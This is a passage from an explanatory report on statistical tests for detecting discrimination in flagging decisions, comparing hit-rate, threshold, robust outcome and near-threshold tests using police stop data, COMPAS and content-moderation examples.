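- Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied reward models, which rate a chatbot's possible answers during training. These agreed with human preferences less often for African American Language than for White Mainstream English, with accuracy 4% lower on average.
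- Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services. On one set of test posts, Amazon's service had an AUC of 86% for posts about women and 68% for posts about Black people. These groups are the people whom the posts discuss, who may not be the people who wrote them.

Training can narrow the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a screening model for English and ten Indian languages. Its F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of violations caught, was 0.89 in English and averaged 0.88 in the other languages. Similar F1 scores make a large difference in separability less likely, although hit rates can still differ.

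Weak separability is also easy to confuse with scores that overstate a group's risk, because both can produce more flags and fewer hits. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. If the scores were too high for that dialect, its speakers faced a lower implied threshold, and a low hit rate would correctly indicate a double standard. If the scores were accurate but the classifier could not tell banter from abuse, the implied threshold was the same for everyone.

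If Meta had published a low hit rate for Palestinian comments, the cause could have been its tools' weakness in the Palestinian dialect, the 25% cut-off, or both.

### Missed discrimination and reversed results

Infra-marginality can also hide discrimination. Suppose a platform flags group A's posts above 50% risk and group B's above 25%. Group A has the usual 1,000 posts, so the system flags only the 100 at 80% risk and passes the 200 at 30%. Group B has 870 posts at 2% risk, 30 at 30% and 100 at 95%. The system flags the 130 posts at 30% and 95%, and 104 of them break the rules. Both hit rates are 80%, although the system flags group B's posts at 30% risk and passes group A's at the same risk.

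If group B had 20 rather than 30 posts at 30% risk, its hit rate would be 84%. The hit-rate test would then indicate discrimination against group A, the group with the higher threshold.

Simoiu and colleagues give an example using smooth risk distributions for hypothetical red and blue drivers. Officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, compared with 64% and 44% for blue drivers. Red drivers have the higher search rate and the lower hit rate, so both standard tests indicate discrimination against them. But two different situations would produce these same figures.

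| | Threshold for red drivers | Threshold for blue drivers | Group facing discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar spread of risk in both groups | 30% | 35% | Red |
| Much wider spread among blue drivers | 30% | 25% | Blue |

In the second situation, the base rates are almost equal, about 35% for red drivers and 34% for blue drivers. Blue drivers' risks are about twice as spread out because officers can more easily tell which of them are carrying contraband. The wider spread produces more near-certain cases, which raises the hit rate, and more obviously innocent drivers, which keeps the search rate down despite the low threshold.

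Analysts cannot distinguish the two situations from flag rates and hit rates alone, however many stops the police record. To correct for this statistically, they have to make assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions or use other data.

Simoiu and colleagues argue that such differences could easily arise. If innocent members of a minority expect unfair treatment, they may look as nervous as guilty people, which makes the two harder to tell apart. One group may also be better at hiding contraband. Something similar could happen online if some users replace slurs with coded terms that a classifier does not recognise.

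The average excess explains three ways the inference can go wrong. In a false alarm, hit rates differ even though the thresholds are equal. In missed discrimination, hit rates are equal even though the thresholds differ. In a reversal, the gap in hit rates points to the wrong group.

| Failure | Group | Threshold | Average excess | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | White drivers | 10% | 65 points | 75% |
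| False alarm | Black drivers | 10% | 40 points | 50% |
| Missed discrimination | Group A | 50% | 30 points | 80% |
| Missed discrimination | Group B | 25% | 55 points | 80% |
| Reversal | Red drivers | 30% | 9 points | 39% |
| Reversal | Blue drivers | 25% | 19 points | 44% |

A reversal occurs only when the group with the lower threshold has the higher average excess, and the gap in excess is larger than the gap in thresholds. Blue drivers' threshold is five points lower than red drivers', but their average excess is ten points higher, so their hit rate is five points higher. The hit-rate test is therefore most reliable when the suspected gap in thresholds is large and there is reason to think the groups' risk distributions are similar.

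Simoiu and colleagues also found that the hit-rate test appears to reverse the direction of discrimination in police data from Raleigh, North Carolina. Officers searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers, which indicates discrimination against white drivers under the hit-rate test. But a statistical model that estimates thresholds and risk distributions together gave a search threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which indicates discrimination against Black drivers.

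The true thresholds are unknown, so this conclusion depends on the model. But the data suggest why Black drivers' hit rate might be higher despite a lower threshold. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search based on an officer seeing suspected contraband, and searches of this kind succeeded 52% of the time. A few such searches could have raised the overall hit rate for Black drivers even if officers searched others in the group on weak suspicion.

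The hit-rate test may have given a false alarm for Asian drivers across the state's 100 largest police departments. Searches found contraband on 26% of Asian drivers and 32% of white drivers, but the estimated thresholds were 13% for Asian drivers and 15% for white drivers, with overlapping margins of error.

### Why equal error rates are not the answer

False positive rates can also differ between groups held to the same threshold. They are an appealing alternative to hit rates because they measure how likely a harmless post is to be flagged. In the base-rate example, where the threshold is 25% for both groups, the system flags 160 of group A's 846 harmless posts (19%) and 144 of group B's 908 (16%). This comparison suggests discrimination against group A, whereas the hit rates suggested discrimination against group B.

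A group with a higher base rate usually has more posts that look risky, and some of these are harmless. The system flags all 100 of group A's posts at 80% risk, including 20 that do not break the rules. It wrongly flags only four such posts from group B. Group A also has fewer harmless posts in total, so the system wrongly flags a larger share of them.

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system can have equal error rates or equal hit rates, but not both. The odds that a flagged post is a violation equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the share of violations caught and divided by the false positive rate. If the platform in the example equalised the last two rates across groups, group A's odds of a hit would still be 1.8 times group B's, because its base-rate odds are 1.8 times as high.

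COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, made this conflict prominent. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that it had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The developers of COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct in both groups. Both sides compared averages that included cases far from the threshold, so neither comparison could establish whether the two groups faced the same standard.

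Corbett-Davies and Goel used the same data to estimate defendants' risk of violent reoffending. The police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose a court should detain defendants before trial when their estimated risk is at least 25%. To equalise false positive rates with the least overall harm, it would instead have to use thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. The 2018 version of the paper reverses these two numbers, but its conclusion that white defendants would face an overly strict threshold makes sense only in the order given here.

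By the formula c = (1 − p)/p, a court using those thresholds would treat a missed violent offence as 4.9 times as bad as a needless detention when the defendant was white, but only 2.2 times as bad when the defendant was Black. The court would jail white defendants with a 20% risk but release Black defendants with a 30% risk. If the victims mostly came from the defendants' own communities, the harm from the more lenient threshold would fall mostly on Black communities. Equalising error rates would therefore introduce the kind of double standard the hit-rate test is meant to find.

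Supporters of equal error rates argue that requiring them encourages developers to collect better information about the group that suffers more mistakes. That would help in cases like the separability example, where group B's false positive rate is 13% and group A's is 1%. But a higher false positive rate does not always mean worse information. In the Broward County data, the AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants.

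Worse information can even make the rates more equal. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually made low-risk and high-risk Black defendants harder to tell apart, which moved more of their estimated risks below the 25% threshold. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing. At that point, the court would have detained Black defendants largely by chance instead of detaining the most dangerous.

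False positive rates also depend on cases that nobody would consider flagging. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of posts that say "Happy birthday!" If group A's members in the base-rate example also posted 1,000 such greetings, their false positive rate would fall from 19% to 9%, below group B's 16%. The system would treat every other post as before, and the hit rate would stay at 47%.

The miss rate, the share of violations that a system fails to catch, has a similar weakness, which users can exploit. Bakalar and colleagues imagine bad actors who flood a platform with harassment that is easy to detect. The system catches all of it, which lowers that group's miss rate. A platform committed to equal miss rates would then have to raise the group's threshold, letting through more of its less obvious harassment.

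## Correcting the test with group totals alone

An outside auditor often has only totals for each group: the number of cases, how many the system flagged and how many flags were hits. These give two rates per group, the flag rate and the hit rate, but those rates depend on at least three unknowns: the threshold, the base rate and the spread of the group's risks. Collecting more totals for the same two groups doesn't help. The auditor has to add an assumption about how people behave, the shape of the risk distributions, or how one group's distribution compares with the other's.

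### If drivers respond to the risk of a search

Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, chose an assumption about behaviour. In their model, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2001, drivers weigh the risk of a search before they carry drugs. Drivers come in many types, each defined by race and by everything else an officer can see, such as a rented car or too much luggage. A driver gains u by carrying drugs and avoiding a search, and loses j if officers search the car. If officers search a share γ of the drivers of that type, carrying drugs is worth on average

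(1 − γ)u − γj

Leaving the drugs at home has a payoff of zero, so drivers are indifferent between carrying them and not when γ = u/(u + j). If officers search drivers of a given type more often than that, none of them carry drugs, and if officers search less often, all of them do.

Officers gain 1 from each find and lose t on each search, so they want to search any type of driver whose chance of carrying drugs is above t. Suppose t is 30% and half the drivers of one type carry drugs. Officers search every driver of that type, so those drivers stop carrying drugs, and officers no longer want to search them. Behavior is stable only when exactly 30% of that type carry drugs and officers search just enough of them to keep the share at 30%.

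The same happens with every type, so every search has a 30% chance of success and the hit rate equals the threshold. Search rates can still differ. Officers search 20% of drivers who stand to gain 1 and lose 4, and 33% of those who stand to gain 2 and lose 4, but find drugs on 30% of both. A prejudiced officer is more willing to search drivers of one race, which lowers t and therefore the hit rate for that race.

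Knowles and colleagues applied the hit-rate test to 1,590 searches by the Maryland State Police on Interstate 95 between January 1995 and January 1999. The police had to keep these records after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued them over racial profiling. About 63% of the searches were of Black drivers, who made up 18% of motorists on the road according to a study for the ACLU. The hit rates were 34% for Black drivers, 32% for white drivers and 11% for Hispanic drivers. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the figures were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers and with prejudice against Hispanic drivers, although the data included only 97 searches of Hispanic drivers.

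The result for Black drivers did not hold in the rest of the state. Sanga (2009), in *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, reproduced it on I-95 and then added the same police force's searches on other roads.

| Searches by the Maryland State Police | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-95, 1995–99 (replication) | 33% | 35% | 12% |
| All roads, 1995–99 | 35% | 29% | 10% |
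| I-95, 1995–2006 | 28% | 26% | 8% |
| Other roads, 1995–2006 | 41% | 29% | 10% |

The last two rows also raise a problem for the model. It predicts equal hit rates if officers had the same threshold for white drivers on every road, but searches of white drivers succeeded 28% of the time on I-95 and 41% elsewhere. Sanga suggests that the police may have searched too much on I-95 because of its reputation for drug trafficking, or valued finds there more because they tended to be larger. Either would mean that thresholds vary by place, and a group that drives more in heavily searched places would have a lower hit rate even without prejudice. Comparing drivers within the same neighbourhood reduced the gap between Black and white drivers from 9.8 to 7.7 percentage points, so location explained some of the gap but not most of it.

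The criminologists Robin Engel and Rob Tillyer object to the equilibrium itself. According to Simoiu and colleagues' summary of Engel and Tillyer's 2008 article, the model holds only if officers and drivers are rational and every driver knows exactly how likely a search is. Engel and Tillyer also argue that a low hit rate can't show an officer's motive. An officer who wrongly believes that members of a group often carry drugs will search them too much, even without disliking them.

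In a follow-up paper, *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Dharmapala and Ross (2003) changed two details of the model. They accounted for police often never seeing a potential offender, and distinguished between more and less serious offences. With these changes, the Maryland data were consistent with prejudice against Black men, no prejudice, or prejudice in the opposite direction, depending on which kind of equilibrium existed.

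In 2006, the economists Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang proposed a test that does not depend on such an equilibrium but requires the race of each officer. If white officers simply search more than Black officers, perhaps because they find searches less trouble, they should search both Black and white drivers more. If they search Black drivers more but white drivers less, at least one group of officers must be treating drivers differently by race. A similar comparison applies to hit rates. In data from the Florida Highway Patrol, Anwar and Fang found that officers of different races searched differently, but they could not reject the hypothesis that no group was more prejudiced than the others.

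That result leaves open whether all the officers were prejudiced. Simoiu and colleagues point out that the test cannot detect discrimination when officers of different races are similarly biased. Mason, an economist at Florida State University, applied another test to Florida Highway Patrol data and found bias against Black men and Latino drivers among all groups of officers, the pattern that Anwar and Fang's test would not detect.

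In a flagging system, one model usually makes all the decisions, so there are no officers to compare. A platform that buys classifiers from two companies could compare how each treats two groups, but if both companies trained on similar data, their models may share a bias.

### Whether people can respond to a model they cannot see

The Maryland model would make the hit-rate test valid in moderation or benefits only if people broke the rules deliberately and stopped when the risk of a flag became too high. Spammers and organised fraudsters might do this, but a claimant who forgets to report a pay rise will not. Flagging more people who make such mistakes doesn't reduce their violations, so it doesn't bring their risk of violating down to the threshold.

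They would also have to know their chance of being flagged. Drivers can see patrol cars and hear about searches from friends. Someone who posts on Instagram learns only what happened to their own comments, and when Meta lowered its cut-offs in October 2023, it did not tell the people affected. Benefit claimants have even less information, since they may make one claim in several years and never learn that a model scored it.

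Heavy users can learn a good deal by trial and error, but they may use what they learn differently from the drivers in the model. Those drivers can only choose whether to carry drugs and can't become a different type of driver, whereas an abusive user can keep posting abuse by replacing a banned slur with a coded term. Harmless posts, such as quotations and jokes between friends, then make up a larger share of the posts that still contain the slur, so the hit rate for those posts falls even though the threshold has not changed.

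A fixed cut-off creates a further difficulty because the equilibrium depends on officers searching only some drivers of each type. A model with a fixed cut-off flags every post with a given set of features or none of them. If users knew the cut-off and responded rationally, those above it would stop breaking the rules and those below it would face no risk of being flagged, so no group would settle at the threshold. Benefit investigations come closer to the equilibrium model when staff are scarce and the agency picks some high-scoring claims at random.

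An operator can check directly whether the equilibrium holds. In an appendix, Knowles and colleagues note that if drivers don't respond to the risk of a search, those who look more suspicious are more likely to be guilty, whereas in equilibrium all the drivers whom officers search are equally likely to be guilty. For a flagging system, the equilibrium would mean that posts scored 0.95 break the rules no more often than posts scored just above the cut-off. An operator whose higher scores do indicate higher risk has evidence against the equilibrium. Outsiders can't see the scores, but they can compare a group's hit rates across policy areas. If these differ a lot, either the thresholds vary or people are not responding as the model requires.

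### How the threshold test works

Simoiu and colleagues make no assumption about how drivers respond. Their threshold test, which produced the Raleigh estimates, instead assumes a shape for the risk distributions and looks for the thresholds that best explain the observed search and hit rates. It treats each stop as a three-step process:

1. The officer sees a driver of race r in police department d and judges the probability p that the driver has contraband. This probability is a random draw from the risk distribution for that race and department.
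2. The officer searches the driver if p is at or above a threshold t_rd, which can differ for every race in every department.
3. A search finds contraband with probability p.

The test models each group's risks with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 determined by two numbers. The mean φ is the group's base rate among stopped drivers, and the total count λ controls how tightly the risks cluster around that mean. The lower λ is, the more drivers differ in how risky they look, and the better officers can distinguish them. In the earlier example, where officers actually discriminated against blue drivers, λ was about 31 for red drivers and 6 for blue drivers.

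Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (φ, λ and t) but only two observed rates. With four races and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. To close the gap, the test assumes that race and department contribute separately to the risk distribution:

φ_rd = logit⁻¹(φ_r + φ_d) and λ_rd = exp(λ_r + λ_d)

Here, logit⁻¹ converts log-odds into a probability. The first equation means that if stopped white drivers have twice the odds of carrying contraband in one city as in another, the same must be true of stopped Black, Hispanic and Asian drivers. The second makes a similar assumption about λ. Differences between departments can then help separate thresholds from risks. The risk distributions now need only 206 numbers, so with the 400 thresholds there are 606 unknowns for the 800 rates.

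In general, with R groups and D departments, there are 2(D + R − 1) + DR unknowns and 2DR rates. With two groups, that is 4D + 2 unknowns and 4D rates, so there are always two more unknowns than rates, however many departments are added. An auditor therefore needs at least three groups or further assumptions. The test makes one such assumption, that a race's thresholds in different departments are scattered around a common average. This makes the estimates more stable for departments that rarely stop members of some group.

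The calculation is slow because it has to try many combinations of values for the unknowns. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* replaces the beta curves with the bell-curve signals described earlier, which cuts the time from hours to minutes. One version can process 22 million stops in half an hour.

### What the threshold test found in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues ran the test on 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014. The credible interval in the table has a 95% probability of containing the true threshold if the model is right.

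| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

Black drivers' hit rate is only three points below white drivers', but their estimated threshold is less than half as high. The estimated thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers are almost the same, although the hit rates suggest that Hispanic drivers are treated much worse than Black drivers.

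The threshold test disagrees more with the simpler tests within individual departments. Search rates and hit rates both indicated discrimination against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments and against white drivers in one. In the other 42, including Raleigh, the two rates gave conflicting results. The threshold test found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

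Several checks support these results. Probable-cause searches must meet a higher standard than some other searches, so a group with fewer of them could have a lower average threshold without discrimination. Counting only probable-cause searches raised all the estimated thresholds, but the gap remained: 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. When the researchers replaced race with the day of the week, where discrimination was unlikely, the estimated thresholds hardly differed. Random variation in officers' thresholds from stop to stop also made little difference.

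One innocent explanation remains possible because the records do not include the suspected offence. Officers may reasonably search at a lower probability when they suspect a more serious crime. If they more often suspected Black drivers of carrying cocaine than marijuana, and were right to do so, this could lower the estimated threshold for searching those drivers.

### How much depends on the shape of the curve

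Gaebler and Goel criticise the threshold test, which Goel helped to develop, for depending on the exact form of the model. They argue that the data alone don't determine the answer. North Carolina's officers searched about 3% of the white drivers they stopped, so the records contain no search outcomes for the other 97%. The test has to infer the rest from the assumed curve, including the number of drivers just below the threshold.

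The implied threshold depends on which plausible curve is assumed. For a group with a base rate of 10%, a flag rate of 10.5% and a hit rate of 60%, the implied threshold is 30% with bell-curve signals and about 35% with a beta distribution. That difference of about five points is as large as the gap between red and blue drivers' thresholds in the earlier example. Using the same family of curves for every group may cancel some of the error, but not if the groups' true distributions have different shapes.

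Lumpy distributions make this worse. In the first example of the hit-rate test, group A's threshold was 50%, but any threshold above 30% and up to 80% would have flagged the same 100 posts, the ones at 80% risk. Fitting a smooth curve would still give a single precise threshold. Moderation data may well be lumpy, because thousands of posts can contain the same phrase or image.

The fitted model reproduced North Carolina's figures well, with typical errors of 0.1 percentage points for search rates and 2.9 for hit rates. A close fit was not guaranteed with 606 unknowns and 800 rates, so it is some evidence that race and department contribute separately. It is weaker evidence for the beta curves, since another family of curves might have fitted just as well and given different thresholds.

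### What could stand in for police departments

To use the threshold test in moderation, an auditor would need units that can replace departments. Every group has to appear in each unit, and risks have to differ between units in about the same way for every group.

Countries or regional markets are the closest equivalent if the groups are, say, women and men or several religions. The assumption would fail if a war or an election made one religion's posts riskier in one country but not another's posts there. For welfare, local benefit offices could work the same way.

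Languages are less suitable as units. If the groups are language communities, each appears in only one unit, leaving nothing to compare. Even when several groups share a language, the classifier may perform much worse on one group's dialect than on another's. The test's assumption that the language affects both groups' separability equally would then be false.

Policy areas have the advantage that the same people post in all of them. But a group that often breaks the spam rules may rarely break the hate speech rules, so moving from one policy to another won't necessarily change every group's base rate in the same direction.

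Central control can make estimation easier. If a platform holds each group to one threshold in every market, there are only R thresholds to estimate instead of DR. Two groups and three markets then give 10 unknowns and 12 rates, so a third group is no longer needed. This works only if each group's implied threshold is the same in every market. A uniform cut-off does not guarantee that, because it corresponds to different standards of evidence wherever the scores are miscalibrated. The cut-off itself may also vary, as it did when Meta used different cut-offs in the Palestinian territories and the rest of the Middle East.

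### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel try to determine only which group has the lower threshold, without estimating the thresholds themselves. Their robust outcome test reports discrimination against a group only if the system flags that group more often and those flags are correct less often. If one group has both a higher flag rate and a higher hit rate than the other, the test is inconclusive.

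The test is guaranteed to be right if decisions follow a threshold and the risk distributions satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property. The property holds if group B's share of the cases at each risk level only rises, or only falls, as risk increases. The share can change quickly in some places and stay flat in others, but it can't reverse direction. The property fails if group B is overrepresented among both very safe and very risky cases.

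Two beta distributions satisfy the condition if their curves cross exactly once. Having the same total count λ is enough, whatever their means. In their 2024 draft, Gaebler and Goel wrote that equal variance was enough, but they corrected this in the version published in *PNAS* in March 2025. Beta distributions with equal variances but different means can have quite different total counts, and their curves can then cross twice.

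To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that group B has the higher flag rate and the lower hit rate, but that its threshold is the same as group A's or higher. The condition rules this out, whichever group has the higher base rate:

- If B's base rate is lower, the condition implies that no more of B's cases than A's lie above any given level of risk. A threshold at least as high as A's can only reduce B's flags further, so B can't have the higher flag rate.
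- If B's base rate is the same or higher, the condition implies that B's cases above any given level of risk are on average at least as risky as A's. A threshold at least as high as A's can only raise that average, so B can't have the lower hit rate.

Group B must therefore have the lower threshold. Under this condition, one of the two simple comparisons is always right. The auditor doesn't know which one, because that depends on the base rates, but doesn't need to know when the two agree. Gaebler and Goel's *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* extends the proof to decision-makers without a sharp threshold, as long as their chance of acting rises with risk in a similar way for both groups.

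The test also covers unintentional double standards. Gaebler and Goel count it as discrimination if a bank applies one cut-off to scores that underestimate one group's chance of repaying, because they define thresholds in terms of the true risk. Since the test concerns this implied threshold, it could detect a platform's model whose scores are too high for one group.

### Simulations and California's police stops

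No real data satisfy the condition exactly, so the researchers tested how much small violations matter. They estimated risk distributions for loan applicants, defendants assessed with COMPAS, pedestrians stopped by New York police, and law students who would later take the bar exam. The condition held approximately in each case. They then calculated each test's result for every combination of thresholds for Black and white people, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of risk.

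The robust test almost always identified the right group when it indicated discrimination, and it was almost always inconclusive when the thresholds were equal. The ordinary hit-rate test often indicated discrimination where there was none, or against the favoured group. These results depend on how well the researchers' models estimated risk. The models had AUCs between 68% and 79%, so they probably missed some of what real decision-makers knew.

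In the simulations, the robust test's main weakness was that it missed discrimination when base rates differed a lot. Suppose two groups have bell-curve signals and base rates of 10% and 5%, the classifier has an AUC of 0.92 for both, and one group faces a threshold of 30% while the other faces a lower one. The test detects discrimination against the group with the higher base rate once its threshold falls below about 25%, but the threshold for the group with the lower base rate has to fall below about 11.5%. Above that level, the group with the lower base rate still has fewer flags, so the test is inconclusive.

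Gaebler and Goel applied the corrected test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in searches by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in searches by 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the other cases. The hit-rate test alone would have indicated discrimination against white people, relative to Black people, in about a third of the agencies. Gaebler and Goel doubt that result because it conflicts with many earlier studies.

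They could not check the condition in the California data, because officers recorded many details only when they carried out a search. Their best evidence is that the condition held approximately for New York's pedestrian stops. That is a reasonable guide, but most of the California stops are traffic stops, where officers may see different things.

On the North Carolina figures, the test would indicate discrimination against Black drivers in the same 57 departments where search rates and hit rates agreed, and would be inconclusive in 42. It would also be inconclusive for Asian drivers statewide, who were searched less often and had a lower hit rate than white drivers. This avoids the hit-rate test's probable false alarm, but in Raleigh the test would miss the lower threshold for Black drivers that the threshold test found.

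Splitting the data more finely is not always an improvement. Gaebler and Goel give the example of police who use a lower threshold in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. Comparing people only within each neighbourhood would hide this pattern. An auditor who compared religious groups only within each market could likewise miss the effect of Meta's 25% cut-off for the Palestinian territories.

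### The robust test on the earlier examples

The table shows the results of the robust test for four of the earlier examples. In the third example, group B had 20 posts at 30% risk and 100 that were almost certainly violations.

| Example | Higher flag rate | Lower hit rate | Robust test | Actual lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different base rates | A (30% v 22%) | B (35% v 47%) | Inconclusive | Neither |
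| Different separability | B (20% v 10%) | B (40% v 90%) | Against B | Neither |
| More near-certain violations in B | B (12% v 10%) | A (80% v 84%) | Inconclusive | B |
| Red and blue drivers, wider spread in blue | Red (71% v 64%) | Red (39% v 44%) | Against red | Blue |

The result for different base rates is correct because the condition is met. At each risk level, for every 100 posts from group B, group A has 90 at 2% risk, 100 at 30% and 500 at 80%. Group A's share keeps rising with risk, so the guarantee applies. In the third example, the robust test misses the lower threshold for group B, but it doesn't wrongly report discrimination against group A, as the hit-rate test does.

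The robust test is wrong in the separability example because group A has both the safest posts, at 1.1% risk, and the riskiest, at 90%, while group B's lie in between. As risk increases, group A's share of posts therefore falls and then rises again. Both groups face a 30% threshold, but group A's posts are easier to judge, so it has fewer flags and a higher proportion of them are correct.

This kind of failure can occur with ordinary distributions. If two groups have the same base rate, the condition can hold only if their risk distributions are identical, because under the condition, different distributions would mean that one group had higher risks overall and therefore a higher base rate. So the guarantee doesn't hold whenever a classifier separates violations better in one of two groups with equal base rates. Gaebler and Goel warn that the test may be wrong when one group is substantially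 easier to judge than another.

### Why weak classifiers can mislead the robust test

Differences in separability are a particular danger in moderation because classifiers work unevenly across languages and dialects. Tonneau and colleagues found that Perspective was far better at detecting hateful tweets in French than in Turkish, so auditors would have no reason to expect the condition to hold between users of the two languages.

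A weak classifier always makes hits less likely, but the robust test falsely reports discrimination only if the system also flags the group more often. With bell-curve signals and a 10% base rate in both groups, whether that happens depends on the threshold.

| Threshold for both groups | AUC 0.92: flag rate, hit rate | AUC 0.76: flag rate, hit rate | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.5%, 60% | 4.9%, 41% | Inconclusive |
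| 15% | 18%, 44% | 20%, 25% | Wrongly against the group with the weaker classifier |

More of the cases that the weaker classifier cannot tell apart fall above the lower threshold. In this example, the false alarm appears when the threshold is below about 17%, which is not far above the base rate. Welfare screening could have a threshold that low if an agency investigates claims with only a modest chance of being wrong.

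Hate speech is much rarer, at well under 1% of tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' samples, and platforms usually require far more certainty than that. If the signals followed bell curves, a weak classifier would mostly produce fewer flags and an inconclusive test. The greater danger comes from large batches of ambiguous posts that all score above the threshold, like the insult in the separability example. Such batches probably exist, since many of the highest-scoring tweets in that study were offensive but not hateful. Lowering the threshold, as Meta did during the war, would bring more such batches above it.

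Before relying on the robust test, a platform can compare its classifier's AUC across groups, using random samples that include posts it did not flag. A large difference is a good reason to distrust a finding of discrimination, though a similar AUC doesn't prove that the condition holds. The difference may also be a reason for complaint in itself. Gaebler and Goel suggest that when one group is much harder to judge, the decision-maker may be ignoring useful information, as lenders did when they refused loans to minority neighbourhoods without looking at individual applicants' finances.

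## Testing flagged items near the threshold

An auditor who can see a model's scores doesn't have to assume anything about how people behave or how their risk is distributed. The system records a score for every post and the operator knows the cut-off, so the auditor can identify the marginal posts as those that scored close to it. If reviewers label enough of these, the share that break the rules estimates the implied threshold. Economists call a comparison of marginal cases across groups a marginal outcome test. This test is hard to run on human decisions because police records, for example, don't show which searches an officer nearly decided against.

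### Prevalence at the threshold

Bakalar and colleagues describe a version of this test for Facebook's models, which they call the prevalence at the threshold. For a cut-off t, it works as follows:

1. Choose a window of scores from t − d to t + d.
2. Draw a random sample of one group's posts from that window, including posts just below the cut-off, which the system passed.
3. Have reviewers label each post 1 if it breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't.
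4. Give each post a weight of [1 − (|s − t|/d)³]³, where s is its score. The weight is 1 at the cut-off and falls to 0 at the edges of the window.
5. Fit a straight line to the weighted labels, Y = β₀ + β₁(s − t).
6. Read off the line's height at the cut-off, β₀. This is the estimate of the implied threshold.

The auditor repeats the steps for the other group and checks whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. If the groups have different cut-offs, as they did on Instagram in October 2023, the auditor needs a separate window around each cut-off.

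Averaging the labels in the window would be simpler, but the result would usually be too low. Violations are rare, so low scores are more common than high ones, and most posts in the window come from its lower end. In the hypothetical example below, the cut-off is 0.80, the window runs from 0.70 to 0.90, and the scores are calibrated.

| Score | Posts | Expected violations | Weight of each post |
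|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 500 | 360 | 0.12 |
| 0.76 | 300 | 228 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 160 | 1 |
| 0.84 | 100 | 84 | 0.82 |
| 0.88 | 50 | 44 | 0.12 |

The plain average is 76%, although the implied threshold is 80%. Weighting the posts by closeness raises the average to 78%, and the fitted line gives 80%. The plain average's error matters because it can differ between groups, which is the infra-marginality problem on a smaller scale. If another group's posts were spread evenly over the same window, their plain average would be 80%, and the auditor would see a four-point gap between two groups that face the same threshold.

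The line removes the error completely here because risk rises in a straight line with the score. If the true relationship curves within the window, the estimate will be slightly off. A narrower window reduces that error but leaves fewer posts to label.

There is little public evidence on how much companies use such tests. Bakalar and colleagues present theirs as part of one team's work on Facebook's production systems, but illustrate it with an imaginary bullying policy and don't report thresholds for a real one. In *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (2023), Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues, most of them members of Meta's Responsible AI team, extended the idea to ranked feeds and tried it on public film ratings. Neither paper establishes whether Meta applies such a test to its moderation today.

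### The labels and group data an auditor needs

The ordinary hit-rate test uses only flagged cases, but the window also includes cases that the system passed. In moderation this adds a little work, since a reviewer can read a passed post as easily as a flagged one. A welfare agency, however, would have to investigate claimants whom its model had cleared. For some decisions, the missing outcomes can't be observed at all, such as whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

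An auditor with labels only for flagged cases can still fit a line to those above the cut-off, but the estimate then comes from the end of the line, where it is least certain. If scores are evenly spread, the auditor needs nearly four times as many labels to match the precision of an estimate from the middle.

The auditor also has to know which group each person belongs to. According to Bakalar and colleagues, internet platforms may ask for users' age and gender but rarely collect or infer their race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. They say they have sometimes lacked the data for an analysis because of unresolved conflicts between privacy and fairness. Some practitioners infer group membership instead, but Bakalar and colleagues expect this to increase errors by orders of magnitude.

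Errors in inferring people's groups tend to hide discrimination. Suppose the implied thresholds are 80% for group A and 50% for group B, and 20% of the people in each inferred group really belong to the other. The auditor will measure about 74% and 56%, which shrinks the gap from 30 points to 18. If the inference is wrong more often for people whose posts the model also misjudges, the distortion could be larger, or it could widen the gap instead.

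The number of labels depends mainly on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. A standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two implied thresholds. The factor 7.85 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size between them and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none.

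| Implied thresholds to tell apart | Labelled posts per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 |

These figures are for equally weighted posts. With the weights above, posts near the edges of the window add little information, so telling 80% from 70% takes about 410 labels per group if the scores are evenly spread.

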